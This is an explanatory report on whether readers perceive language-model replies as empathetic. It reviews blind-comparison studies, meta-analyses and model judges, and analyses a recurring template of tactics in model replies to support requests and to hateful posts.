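# Empathy in replies written by language models, and its use in answering hateful or sensitive messages

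## What empathy means in a written reply

An empathetic written reply shows some understanding of what a person thinks or feels, or some concern for how they are doing. People have long sent such replies to friends in trouble. They now also receive them from language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting the next piece. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), many people now bring their anxieties, relationship problems and grief to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which all run on such models. Other people write empathetic replies to strangers who post hate on social media, hoping they will stop or think again.

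Psychologists who study emotional support ask whether readers find a language model's replies empathetic, and whether they still do after learning that a machine wrote them. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Generated Empathy* that readers tend to rate the words highly and the machine less highly. Researchers who study online hate ask whether an empathetic reply can change what a hostile person believes or does, and whether it still can when a machine writes it.

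Whether a reply sounds caring and whether it changes or helps its reader should be considered together, because neither guarantees the other. A grieving person may find a message beautifully written and feel just as alone an hour later, while someone who posts insults may delete them after a curt warning. Ratings of a message's warmth therefore don't measure whether it helped, and counts of deleted posts don't measure whether anyone felt understood.

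Two invented messages make this easier to discuss. One is a public post on a town's social media page:

> I've got nothing against anyone personally, but this town was better before the immigrants came. They take the flats, they take the doctor's appointments and they give nothing back. You can't trust them around your things either.

The other is private, and its author might send it to a friend, a volunteer on a support line or a chatbot:

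> My dad died three weeks ago. I was supposed to visit him that weekend and I cancelled because I was tired. If I'd gone, he'd still be here. Everyone else seems to have gone back to normal.

The immigrant post contains no slur or threat. The bereavement message expresses guilt and includes a factual claim, which may well be false, that a visit would have saved the father's life. A kind reply has to address both the guilt and the claim.

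### The parts of empathy

The psychologist Mark Davis told the Association for Psychological Science that with empathy, "everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." In September 2026 Davis, Konrath, Breithaupt and a dozen colleagues published *What We Talk About When We Talk About Empathy*, which proposes a common vocabulary. They want researchers to avoid the "jingle fallacy", which is assuming that two different things are the same because they share a name, and the "jangle fallacy", which is giving one thing several names. They keep "empathy" only as an umbrella word and ask researchers to name the particular process they mean.

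Three of those processes matter most for written replies. Perspective taking means working out what another person thinks or feels by modeling it in one's own mind. Vicarious affect means feeling something similar to what another person feels because that person feels it. Compassion, which Davis and colleagues pair with sympathy, means concern for another person's welfare and the wish to relieve their suffering.

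If a friend reads the bereavement message and works out that the cancelled visit hurts more than the line about everyone else going back to normal, that is perspective taking. It can involve little feeling, and a confidence trickster needs it as much as a nurse does. If the friend feels some of the grief too, that is vicarious affect, which may not help the bereaved person if the friend finds the message too painful to answer. Compassion is wanting to help, and the friend can have plenty of it without sharing the grief. All three also apply to emotions other than sorrow. Brett Murphy, a psychologist quoted in the Penn State Social Science Research Institute's *'Expanding Empathy' series to explore morality, empathy and future research* (2026), wants the discussion of empathy to cover people's responses to good news and pride as well.

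The review article *What is Sympathy?* divides the subject a little differently. It separates affective empathy, in which I know that the feeling I share is yours, from emotional contagion, in which I pick up a mood without noticing where it came from. It also distinguishes two kinds of perspective taking, imagining what you are going through and imagining what I would go through in your place. Someone answering the immigrant post could use the first by writing "think how the family across the road feels when they read this", or the second by writing "how would you feel if your neighbours wrote this about you?"

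That example points to two different kinds of reply that people call empathetic. A friend who answers the bereavement message expresses empathy for the reader. Someone who asks the author of the immigrant post to think of the family across the road is trying to make the reader feel empathy for somebody else. Evidence that people find a chatbot's condolences warm is therefore not yet evidence that a chatbot can persuade a hostile stranger to take someone else's perspective, and treating it as such is an example of the jingle fallacy.

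### Felt, expressed and perceived

What a writer feels, what the text expresses and what a reader perceives can also differ. In *The empathy cycle*, the psychologist Barrett-Lennard described this in exchanges between people, which he split into phases: an inner response to the other person, an attempt to convey the understanding, and the other person's reception of it. Barrett-Lennard saw "considerable slippage" between these levels and expected measures taken at different phases to agree only moderately at best. Barrett-Lennard's later paper, *The phases and focus of empathy*, calls the last phase received empathy, meaning the awareness of being understood.

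In everyday messages, the empathy a writer feels can differ from the empathy the words express. An old friend in tears over the news may send a bereaved person only three words and a heart, and the person is comforted because they know the friend. An insurance company's letter may open with two gracious sentences of condolence that nobody at the company felt. A language model is a more extreme case because, on the usual view, it has no inner experience of empathy at all when it writes a reply.

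Whether that disqualifies the reply depends on the definition of empathy. In the same later paper, Barrett-Lennard defines empathic understanding as an "active process" of wanting to know what another person is aware of, and wanting is an internal state. The preprint *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* instead proposes defining empathy by the functions it serves in a relationship. It observes that long-standing models of empathy centre on the empathizer's embodied emotional experience, which AI lacks, yet users often report feeling cared for and supported. The functional definition suits a researcher who wants to know what a reply does for its reader, but it doesn't tell a reader whether anyone on the other end cared.

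Discussions of written replies can avoid the dispute by stating what each study measured. Most rating studies measure perceived empathy, which is how empathic a reader judges a message to be, whatever its writer felt. It also matters who the reader is. Many experiments ask outsiders to rate replies to someone else's trouble. An outsider can judge whether a reply to the bereavement message is tactful, but only the person who lost a father can feel understood by it. Inzlicht and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, treat it as an open question whether the people who receive a machine's replies feel understood and cared for, even if third parties rate the replies as warm and consistent.

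### Hate speech and counterspeech

The United Nations defines hate speech as communication of any kind, in speech, writing or behaviour, that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group "on the basis of who they are". The definition lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender as identity factors, and the list is open-ended. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines "pejorative" as prejudiced, contemptuous or demeaning, and "discriminatory" as biased, bigoted or intolerant. It also counts language, social origin, disability and sexual orientation as identity factors.

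The immigrant post is hate speech under this definition, despite its polite opening. It targets a group by origin, and the line about not trusting them around your things demeans every member by implying they are dishonest. A complaint that the council let the town grow faster than its surgeries could cope with would not qualify, because the United Nations excludes remarks about states, their offices and public officials. The definition has no legal force. International human rights law contains no universal definition of hate speech, and its prohibition of incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence is narrower. A post like this one may therefore be legal, and a platform may well leave it up. A reply is often about the only thing another user can do.

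Such a reply is counterspeech, which the Dangerous Speech Project, a nonprofit research team, defines as "any direct response to hateful or harmful speech that seeks to undermine it". *A toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech*, from The Future of Free Speech, lists this definition alongside several others. The word "direct" excludes counternarrative, which offers a different view without answering any particular post, as an essay on what migration has done for the town would. In the United States, people often trace the idea of counterspeech to the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for harmful speech is "more speech, not enforced silence". Buerger (2024), in *Counterspeech*, notes that Brandeis gave no basis for this claim, and that the platform executives who praise counterspeech today don't either.

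Definitions of counterspeech differ on tone and on whom the reply is for. The Mannerheim League for Child Welfare describes counterspeech as humane, empathetic expression. Most other definitions leave tone out, which is necessary for testing whether an empathetic reply works better than a blunt one. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) defines counterspeech as direct responses that encourage users to reconsider their hateful posts, so a reply succeeds if it changes the person who posted. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) also includes support for the people under attack. If a reply comforts an immigrant family but doesn't move the person who wrote the post about immigrants, it fails under the first definition and partly succeeds under the second.

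Empathy is one of several ways to answer a hateful post. Chung and colleagues list others, including presenting facts, pointing out hypocrisy, warning of consequences, denouncing the post, replying with a question and making a joke.

### Four people a reply can serve

Chung and colleagues sort the recipients of counterspeech into the person who posts hate, the person or group under attack, and everyone else who reads the exchange. These can be called the sender, the target and the bystanders. A fourth kind of reader is someone who discloses distress, like the person who wrote the bereavement message, and a reply to them is not counterspeech.

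The writer hopes to change the sender's attitude and, through it, what the sender posts next. A reply to the post about immigrants might be: "It really is hard to get a flat or a doctor here at the moment. But there are families on your street who will read this and know you mean them." The first sentence shows the sender some understanding, a strategy that Chung and colleagues call affiliation. The second invites the sender to take the target's perspective. A writer can do either without the other, and if an experiment sends both at once, researchers can't tell which one worked.

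A reply for the target of a hateful message is meant instead to show that the target is not alone and that many people do not share the sender's view. An example is "I'm sorry you had to read that about yourselves. I live here too and I'm glad you came." This reply expresses compassion and does not try to argue.

Bystanders outnumber everyone else on most threads. Chung and colleagues report that people who write counterspeech more often have bystanders in mind than the sender, and that the readers most worth reaching are those without firm opinions, whom campaigners call the movable middle. A reply meant for them might read: "Some of the people he's talking about work at that surgery. I don't want anyone to think this is how the whole town feels." The writer is addressing other readers rather than the sender, and hopes that others will join in.

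The person who wrote the bereavement message needs a different kind of reply: "I'm so sorry about your dad. Anyone might cancel a visit because they were tired, and I can see why you keep going back to it. Would you like to tell me about him?" This reply treats the guilt as understandable. It neither accepts nor disputes the claim that a visit would have saved the father, which a writer trying to sound warmer might have accepted by mistake.

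A private reply has one reader, but a public one reaches the sender, the people targeted and bystanders at the same time, whomever the writer had in mind. Wording that suits one of them may annoy another. An immigrant family reading the reply to the sender might wonder why a neighbour began by conceding that flats are hard to get, while bystanders might think better of the writer for it. The roles also overlap, since a counterspeaker may be one of the targets, or a bystander who got fed up and replied.

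### How to read the size of an effect

Studies of replies tend to report their effects in either standard deviations or percentage points. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely results vary around their average. Suppose readers score two sets of replies for perceived empathy from 1 to 7. One set averages 4.0 and the other 4.6, and scores within each set have an SD of 1.2. The gap is 0.6 points, or half an SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the second set will be higher than one from the first about 64 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. At 0.2 SD the figure is about 56, and at 0.1 SD it is about 53, a difference too small to notice by eye. Using SDs lets researchers compare studies that use different scales, but the same 0.6-point gap is larger in SDs when readers agree more closely with one another.

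Percentage points suit outcomes that either happen or don't, such as whether someone deletes a hateful post, which Bär and colleagues record. If 10 in 100 people delete their posts without any reply and 13 in 100 do so after one, the effect is 3 percentage points, or three extra deletions for every hundred replies. That is a 30 percent increase, but so is a rise from 1 in 100 to 1.3 in 100, which is three extra deletions for every thousand replies.

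Either kind of figure usually comes with a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, the study has not shown an effect in either direction. A change in attitude also can't be converted directly into a change in behavior. A reply might shift senders' answers on a questionnaire about immigrants by a sizable fraction of an SD without changing how they post, because, as Bär and colleagues point out, people who say they will be civil do not always act that way.

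## The case that language models convey empathy

*In praise of empathic AI*, a 2024 essay by the psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz, argues that if an empathetic reply is meant to make its reader feel understood, its success depends on its words. It adds that language models write such words well, at any hour, for anyone who asks. The four had previously disagreed about what empathy is and whether people should be for or against it. They could agree here because they set aside whether a machine can have empathy and asked how its expressions of empathy make people feel.

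The essay also describes the failings of human empathy. People avoid empathizing with strangers, get tired of empathizing, favour their own ethnic or religious group, and bend rules to help someone they feel for. The four tried ChatGPT on prompts inspired by classic experiments on these habits and found none of them. Its replies were equally warm to strangers and across groups, and they did not become less warm over time. These were informal trials of one product, so the findings are closer to a hypothesis than an established result. The essay adds that people often confide more in a virtual agent because they don't fear its judgement, and that they feel as good afterwards as people who confide in a person.

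They also see dangers. They think a user who doesn't know a machine is writing has been deceived, and that people who get used to unlimited sympathy may come to feel that their friends offer too little. Inzlicht and Cameron later described themselves as "cautious optimists" in *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*. The argument depends on the testable claim that readers, ideally including those in trouble, find a model's words empathic.

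### Blind comparisons

In a blind comparison, researchers collect accounts of personal experiences, get replies from people and from a model, remove the names, and ask raters to score each reply.

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments with 556 participants and published their predictions beforehand. They wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of happy events and five of unhappy ones, and had GPT-4 write five replies to each. To find good human writers, they recruited ten people online to answer all ten accounts, had seven graduate students and research assistants rank the writers, and used only the replies of the best five. Raters then scored, from 1 to 5, how well each reply reflected the emotional state in the account, how compassionate it was and how impersonal, with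 the last score reversed.

In the first experiment, 54 raters who didn't know who wrote each reply gave the model's replies an average of 4.08 and the human replies 3.50. The model's lead was 0.85 points for unhappy accounts and 0.32 for happy ones. In the third experiment, the human writers were five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Blind raters picked the model's reply over the human one 74 percent of the time, and raters who saw truthful labels did so 62 percent of the time. The crisis volunteers did no better than the hand-picked amateurs. In the fourth experiment, where every reply was labeled, raters also scored how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. The model led on all three, most clearly on caring.

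In the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, Ovsyannikova, who has also volunteered on a crisis line, offers fatigue as part of the explanation: "AI doesn't get tired". Fatigue may matter at the end of a real helpline shift, but it can't explain much about ten short written replies. Crisis volunteers also work by telephone, where they can hear a caller's voice and ask another question, and the experiment allowed neither. Only five volunteers wrote replies, so recruiting hundreds of raters gives a precise estimate of how those five people compare with GPT-4, but not of how crisis volunteers in general do.

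Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, tested relationship advice. They took 100 texts from an earlier project, 50 by people and 50 by GPT-4, each advising a friend who faced a break-up. They chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human, and GPT-4 had been told to sound human, so raters had fewer stylistic clues to who wrote each text. In two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants in the final samples, each person rated five texts. Participants were told that a human or an AI had written the texts, which was not always true, except for some in the first experiment who were told nothing about the writer.

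Raters scored each part of empathy separately. For cognitive empathy, roughly what this report calls perspective taking, they rated how far the author "seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee". GPT-4's texts averaged 4.08 against 3.56 for the human texts in the first experiment, and 4.17 against 3.50 in the second. GPT-4's texts also scored about a third of a point higher in both experiments on motivational empathy, which is close to compassion. Neither experiment found a reliable difference in emotional empathy, or vicarious affect.

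Festor and colleagues think the exception fits the theory that a machine cannot share a feeling and so cannot convey it fully. The wording of the question may be a simpler explanation. The question was whether the author seems to have "similar emotions or situations", and a person can score well by mentioning their own break-up, while a model would have to invent one.

The researchers had expected the authorship label to matter most, but their predictions for the first experiment failed, and the label had no significant effect. In the second experiment, which repeated the label on every page, texts labelled as AI scored about 0.3 points lower on overall quality and emotional empathy, regardless of who wrote them. The first result is only weak evidence that labels don't matter, because 288 of the 931 people who started that experiment could not correctly recall what they had been told.

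Readers rate several models highly, not only GPT-4. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues showed replies to posts about work, parenting and relationships to 192 and then 202 raters, who preferred GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral to the human writers. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people with a psychology background and three models answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The human replies averaged 3.71, while GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 all scored between 4.14 and 4.20. The models' scores may be so close because their replies follow much the same pattern, as the title suggests.

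### Pooled results

In *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, a companion to their review *AI-Generated Empathy*, Ong and colleagues combined the results of recent papers and preprints. They compared people's ratings of text written by a model with their ratings of text written by a person, and separately compared ratings of text labelled as AI with ratings of text labelled as human. The review finds that people rate model-written text as more empathetic than human-written text, in line with the blind comparisons above.

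Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies that compared chatbots with doctors, nurses and other health care staff on messages from real patients. Chatbots scored significantly higher on empathy in 13 of them, and the pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). One of the 15, a study by Ayers and colleagues, drew wide attention to the subject in 2023. Clinicians in that study read answers to 195 medical questions from an online forum and rated 45.1 percent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, against 4.6 percent of the physicians' (*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*).

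The figure of 0.87 probably overstates the chatbots' advantage. Dermatologists beat the chatbots in two studies, but Howcroft and colleagues left both out of the pooled estimate, one because it lacked the necessary data and the other to avoid counting data twice. Those are reasonable technical grounds, but the average now includes only studies that the chatbots won. The size of the gap also varied a great deal between studies. Howcroft and colleagues judged that six of the 15 studies had a serious risk of bias and the other nine a moderate one.

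The studies also measured empathy crudely. Fourteen of the 15 used scales that nobody had validated by checking that they measured what they should, usually a single question scored from 1 to 5. Ayers and colleagues asked about "the empathy or bedside manner provided", so a polite answer and a perceptive one could earn the same score. Only one study used an established instrument, the CARE scale, which covers things like whether the clinician let patients tell their story.

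### When the rater is the person in trouble

None of the raters in those 15 health care studies, including the patients among them, rated a reply to their own question. The essay that praised empathic AI had already called for research that starts with the recipient, and some of that research now exists.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives where they would like an empathetic reply, and to choose a human or an AI to answer each. They chose the human 58 percent of the time. Later, 140 of them returned to read up to two replies, each from the source they had chosen and truthfully labelled. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.26 points higher than the human replies on a seven-point scale for empathy, and 0.26 higher for how comforted, cared for and validated they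 made the person feel. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0.04 to 0.47, so the true advantage could be tiny.

This is a better test than the onlooker studies, but it may favour the AI. Each person read the AI's reply to a problem they had chosen to give to an AI, and a human's reply to a problem they had wanted a human to answer. The comparison favours the AI if people give it the problems it is good at, or if they save their hardest problems for humans.

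In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) asked 431 people to imagine that a stranger had sent them one of six real abusive online comments, such as "You're an idiot" or "You deserve to die", and that they had then asked for support. Each participant read three unlabelled replies, written by GPT-4o, a layperson and a mental health professional, and rated how much each reply made them feel heard, listened to and understood. GPT-4o's replies averaged 5.43 out of 7, laypeople's 4.39 and professionals' 4.15. The pattern held among the 239 participants who had suffered abuse online.

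Participants also felt better able to cope after GPT-4o's replies. In a larger collection of replies from four models, the models tended to suggest active steps, such as reporting the abuser, confronting them or finding allies, while laypeople mostly advised ignoring or blocking. The experiment measured only how able to cope people felt, so it doesn't show whether it's wise to confront someone who has just said you deserve to die.

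### Length and effort

Model replies tend to be longer than human ones, and long replies look caring. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), 30 raters scored ChatGPT and Claude at 4.1 out of 5 for compassion and health professionals at 2.6, and longer replies generally scored higher. Bergner and colleagues adjusted for length and still found an advantage for the model. That adjustment relies on having enough long human replies to compare with the model's, so it would be more convincing if people and models had written to the same word count. Length can also convey empathy in itself, because readers know that someone who writes three paragraphs to a bereaved friend has usually taken more trouble than someone who writes one line.

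The human writers may also have had little reason to put much effort into their replies. The health professionals in the Cambridge study were paid modestly and replied to nine scenarios in 8 to 15 minutes, or less than two minutes per reply. Many of the doctors in the health care studies were answering strangers on Reddit without pay.

Wenger and colleagues have the most useful evidence on how much the choice of human writers affects the comparison. In one study, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and participants rated GPT-4o's as 0.83 points more empathic on a seven-point scale. In the next, the researchers reused the better human replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected from selected amateurs and crisis volunteers, and the model's lead fell to 0.18. Some of the drop could be because half the situations in the second study were happy ones, where models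 have less of an advantage. Still, it suggests that much of the usual gap depends on which human writers researchers recruit.

Participants also thought the model had put more effort into its replies than the people had, and the more effort they saw in a reply, the more empathic they found it. A model can easily produce the signs of effort, while a tired nurse with forty messages to answer often can't.

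Hurried strangers are a fair benchmark for someone who would otherwise post on a forum, but a poor one for someone with a good friend to call. None of these experiments compared a model's reply with one from a friend.

### Longer conversations

Some failures of empathy appear only over several replies, such as forgetting what the person said earlier or repeating the same consolation. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) collected 695 conversations between 109 office workers and language models, and had the workers themselves rate both the individual replies and the whole conversation.

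Their scale splits perceived empathy into seven behaviours that a user can observe. The model can show that it understands the user's emotion, show that it understands their reasoning and point of view, reply in a way that suits the moment, express care, and show interest. It can also build on what the user said earlier and take account of their wider circumstances, but a rater who sees only one message and one reply has little basis for judging these two.

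Suh and colleagues found that a single poor reply substantially lowered the rating of the whole conversation, even if the rest went well. People also differed widely in what they wanted, and their explanations often referred to expectations that did not appear in the text. This complicates the argument from tirelessness, because a reliably warm model may still lose its user with one reply that misreads them, and the more replies it writes, the more chances it has to do so. The study had no human partners for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would make fewer such mistakes.

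### Language models as judges of empathy

Collecting human ratings is slow, so researchers increasingly ask language models to score empathy instead. Northwestern researchers tested this on 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged features such as whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more. Their judgements came close to those of three experts in empathic communication, and much closer than those of hundreds of laypeople, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*.

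That supports automated scoring but makes the blind comparisons harder to interpret. Most of their raters were laypeople, and if laypeople are poor at spotting what experts regard as empathic communication, a high lay rating is better evidence that readers liked a reply than that the reply was skilful. This hardly matters for the argument in *In praise of empathic AI*, which rests on the reader's experience.

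Other checks on model judges gave weaker results. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a psychologist and a panel of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini scored the same 173 items. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.69 on whether a chatbot kept proper boundaries and only 0.18 on empathy, though the low figure may reflect the taste of that one psychologist. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), human raters tended only slightly to prefer the conversations that model judges had scored as more empathic, with an odds ratio of about 1.16, where 1 would mean no preference. When Suh and colleagues asked a model to predict, on a five-level scale, how empathic the office workers had found their conversations, it was right about half the time.

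Bergner and colleagues' data show how much a model judge can exaggerate the gap between language models and professionals. GPT-4o rated replies for perspective taking on a seven-point scale, giving the language models 5.86 and the professionals 2.64. When people rated a sample of the replies, they gave GPT-4o's 4.95 and the professionals' 4.23. Both judges rated the models higher, but the gap was more than four times as wide when GPT-4o was the judge. The items and the sample of replies differed somewhat between the two tests, but hardly enough to explain this. Comparisons that rely only on model judges are therefore better evidence of which side is ahead than of the size of its lead.

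### Which models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now old. Howcroft and colleagues' pooled estimate covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the GPT-3.5 studies alone gave a smaller difference of 0.51 SD. Ovsyannikova and colleagues used the same early 2024 version of GPT-4 as Festor and colleagues. Wenger and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Bergner and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Pixtral in the part of their study that GPT-4o scored.

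The newest models tested against human writers were in a June 2026 study of a therapy system with an animated avatar. In *Mind Companion*, Kamber, Brogna and colleagues compared replies by GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with what human therapists had said in real sessions. GPT-5.2 did best of the three in a test with automated judges. Eleven professional psychotherapists then rated its replies above the original therapists' on every dimension, including understanding and collaboration.

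The raters here were experts and the human replies came from professionals at work, which answers part of the complaint about unmotivated writers. But the human replies were spoken by therapists to clients in the room, and the raters read them one at a time. "And what did you do then?" may be exactly right twenty minutes into a session, but seem unimpressive in writing beside a paragraph from GPT-5.2.

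## What makes model replies read as empathic

Raters in a blind comparison see only the replies, so whatever makes them prefer the models' replies must be in the text. Emma Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for the cause in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* by splitting more than 4,500 replies into phrases and recording what each phrase did. Unlike people, the models did much the same things in much the same order nearly every time.

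In the first of the work's two studies, raters scored answers to 101 Reddit posts for empathy. Twenty-seven graduates in psychology or a related subject, who were paid to be as empathetic as they could, wrote 290 of the answers, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote 303. The second study used 1,000 posts and newer versions of the same models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3). Its human answers came from Reddit users who chose to answer, and the researchers took the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words under each post.

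### Ten tactics

Gueorguieva and colleagues started with a list of supportive behaviors from earlier research and revised it as they read replies, ending with ten "tactics". The examples below are possible answers to the bereavement message. Letters mark the seven tactics that appear in the template the researchers later found.

| Tactic | Letter | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
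| Emotional expression | X | Gives their own reaction | "I'm so sorry." |
| Validation | V | Treats the feeling as normal or reasonable | "That's a hard thing to live with." |
| Paraphrasing | P | Restates the person's situation or feelings | "You cancelled because you were tired." |
| Empowerment | E | Praises the person's strength or worth | "He was lucky to have you." |
| Reappraisal | R | Offers another way to see what happened | "You couldn't have known." |
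| Advice | A | Suggests something to do | "Try writing him a letter." |
| Information | I | Gives a fact or a resource | "Many hospices run bereavement groups." |
| Self-disclosure | none | Shares something from their own life | "I lost my mum last year." |
| Assistance | none | Offers to help personally | "I can come round tonight." |
| Questioning | none | Asks about the person | "What was he like?" |

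The coders tagged phrases, not whole sentences. In "It's understandable that you feel guilty," the first three words are validation and the rest is paraphrasing. The coders counted several pieces of advice in a row as one instance.

Models and people both used about five different tactics per reply, but the models used the same ones more consistently. In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased in every reply, gave advice in 96 percent, offered information in 94 percent and validated in 90 percent. The psychology graduates also paraphrased and advised in about nine replies out of ten, but their other tactics varied more. In the second study, the newer models still paraphrased and validated in roughly 90 to 100 percent of replies, though advice fell to about 55 percent for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

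### How the template works

Once each tactic has a letter, a reply becomes a short string such as XPVA. Gueorguieva and colleagues described the common strings with regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text. They wrote the typical opening of a model's reply like this:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

It reads from left to right:

- `^` is the start of the reply, so a match can't begin halfway through.
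- `X?` is one emotional expression or none. The question mark means "once or not at all".
- `[PV]+` is a run of paraphrasing and validation. Square brackets mean "any of these letters", and the plus sign means "one or more", so P, VP and PVPV all fit.
- `[XE]?` is one emotional expression, one piece of empowerment, or neither.
- `[AIP]+` is a run of advice, information and paraphrasing in any order.

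Here is a reply to the bereavement message in the manner of a model:

> I'm so sorry that you lost your dad. It's understandable that you keep going back to the visit you cancelled. It took courage to say so. It might help to write him a letter saying what you'd have told him that weekend. Putting grief into words can make it easier to bear. You had no way of knowing what would happen. You're not alone in this.

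The coding rules break it up as follows.

| Phrase | Tactic | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry that | Emotional expression | X |
| you lost your dad. | Paraphrasing | P |
| It's understandable that | Validation | V |
| you keep going back to the visit you cancelled. | Paraphrasing | P |
| You've shown courage in saying so. | Empowerment | E |
| It might help to write him a letter... | Advice | A |
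| Putting grief into words can make it easier to bear. | Information | I |
| You had no way of knowing what would happen. | Reappraisal | R |
| You're not alone in this. | Validation | V |

The string is XPVPEAIRV. `X?` matches the opening X, `[PV]+` matches PVP, `[XE]?` matches E and `[AIP]+` matches AI. The reply therefore matches, and the pattern covers seven of its nine letters.

A friend might write something more like this:

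> Oh no, I'm so sorry. I put off seeing my mum once and then it was too late, and I was angry with myself for months. What was your dad like? You can ring me tonight if you want to talk about him.

The first sentence is an emotional expression, which fits the pattern. Paraphrasing or validation should come next, but the friend shares a memory, so the match fails at the second tactic. The pattern doesn't include the question or the offer to talk either.

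### How often replies fit

The researchers then extended the pattern. After the opening they added `[VXER]+`, a run of validation, emotional expression, empowerment or reappraisal, then another run of advice, information or paraphrasing, and then both runs once more. A reply also fits if it ends exactly where one of the shorter versions ends. The first reply above does, because its last two letters, RV, make up the first added run.

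| Writer | Replies that fit the opening (%) | Replies that fit the long template (%) | Average share of a fitting reply that the long template covers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| Psychology graduates | 61.0 | 40.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4o | 71.9 | 68.9 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9 | 82.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 81.1 |
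| Reddit commenters | 11.7 | 6.4 | 90.3 |

The opening is easy to fit. "It's understandable that you feel guilty" is enough on its own, because its paraphrase can count toward the last run. The long template is more informative because it describes nearly all of the text in most model replies. The researchers tuned it on the first study's replies, so the second study was the fairer test. In that study, the template fit Llama's replies well and Qwen's less well.

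The low figures for people should be interpreted with care. Matching is strict about how a reply begins, so a comment that opens with "My dad died last year too" fails on the first tactic, even if the rest reads exactly like ChatGPT. Self-disclosure appeared in 68 percent of the Reddit comments and may account for much of the gap. In the first study, people were also told to write as a close friend, at any length, while the models were told to write as a peer supporter in 100 to 150 words. A close friend has more reason to bring up a shared past. But the researchers could not rule out that some of the graduates had used a chatbot, in which case the true human figure would be even lower.

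The coding is also imprecise. Turning one coder's sequence for a reply into another's took 3.7 changes on average, in sequences of about 10.6 tactics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded the second study, and it agreed well with human coding on advice but poorly on reappraisal. Some of these disagreements won't affect the results, because the template puts easily confused tactics, such as paraphrasing and validation, inside the same brackets.

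*HEART* (2026) found a milder version of the same habit in newer models. Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues had people and 16 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, write the next reply in 300 support conversations, and sorted the replies into 15 strategies. Among people, the most common strategy appeared 60 percentage points more often than the rarest. For the four model families, the gap was 71 to 80 points. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which told the models to acknowledge feelings.

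### Why readers might like it

The template begins by showing that the writer has understood, then treats the feeling as reasonable, and only then suggests what to do. Bergner and colleagues, working separately on replies to harassment, proposed that three signals make people feel heard: perspective taking, emotional validation and "action orientation", which means encouraging the person to act. These are close to paraphrasing, validation and advice. Their participants rated GPT-4o's replies higher than the human ones on all three. The gap was widest on action orientation, where GPT-4o scored 5.2 out of 7 and both professionals and laypeople scored about 3.6. Models also suggested more ways of coping, with 5.6 per reply compared with 1.3 for people.

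This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the template explains the models' lead. A direct test would compare the ratings of human replies that fit the template with the ratings of those that don't. Gueorguieva and colleagues had ratings for all 593 replies in the first study but report no such comparison, and they say they did not set out to find the most effective template.

### What models leave out

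None of the 303 model replies in the first study contained self-disclosure, compared with 17 percent of the graduates' replies. Questions were also rare, appearing in 6 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 11 percent of Llama 3.1's and about 1 percent of Qwen2.5's. None of GPT-4 Turbo's replies included an offer of personal help.

The missing self-disclosure may be deliberate. A model that wrote "I lost my dad too" would be making it up, and Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people might find this strange or deceptive. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, tells Claude not to tell even the white lies that many people think are fine for smoothing things over. This rule shows that a developer might make such a choice, but Claude wrote none of the replies in this study, and the makers of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama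 and Qwen may not have done the same.

Honesty can't explain the lack of questions, because a model can ask what someone's father was like and make use of the answer. The one-message limit in the experiment may explain some of it, since the writer never hears the answer, but the human writers had the same limit and asked more questions.

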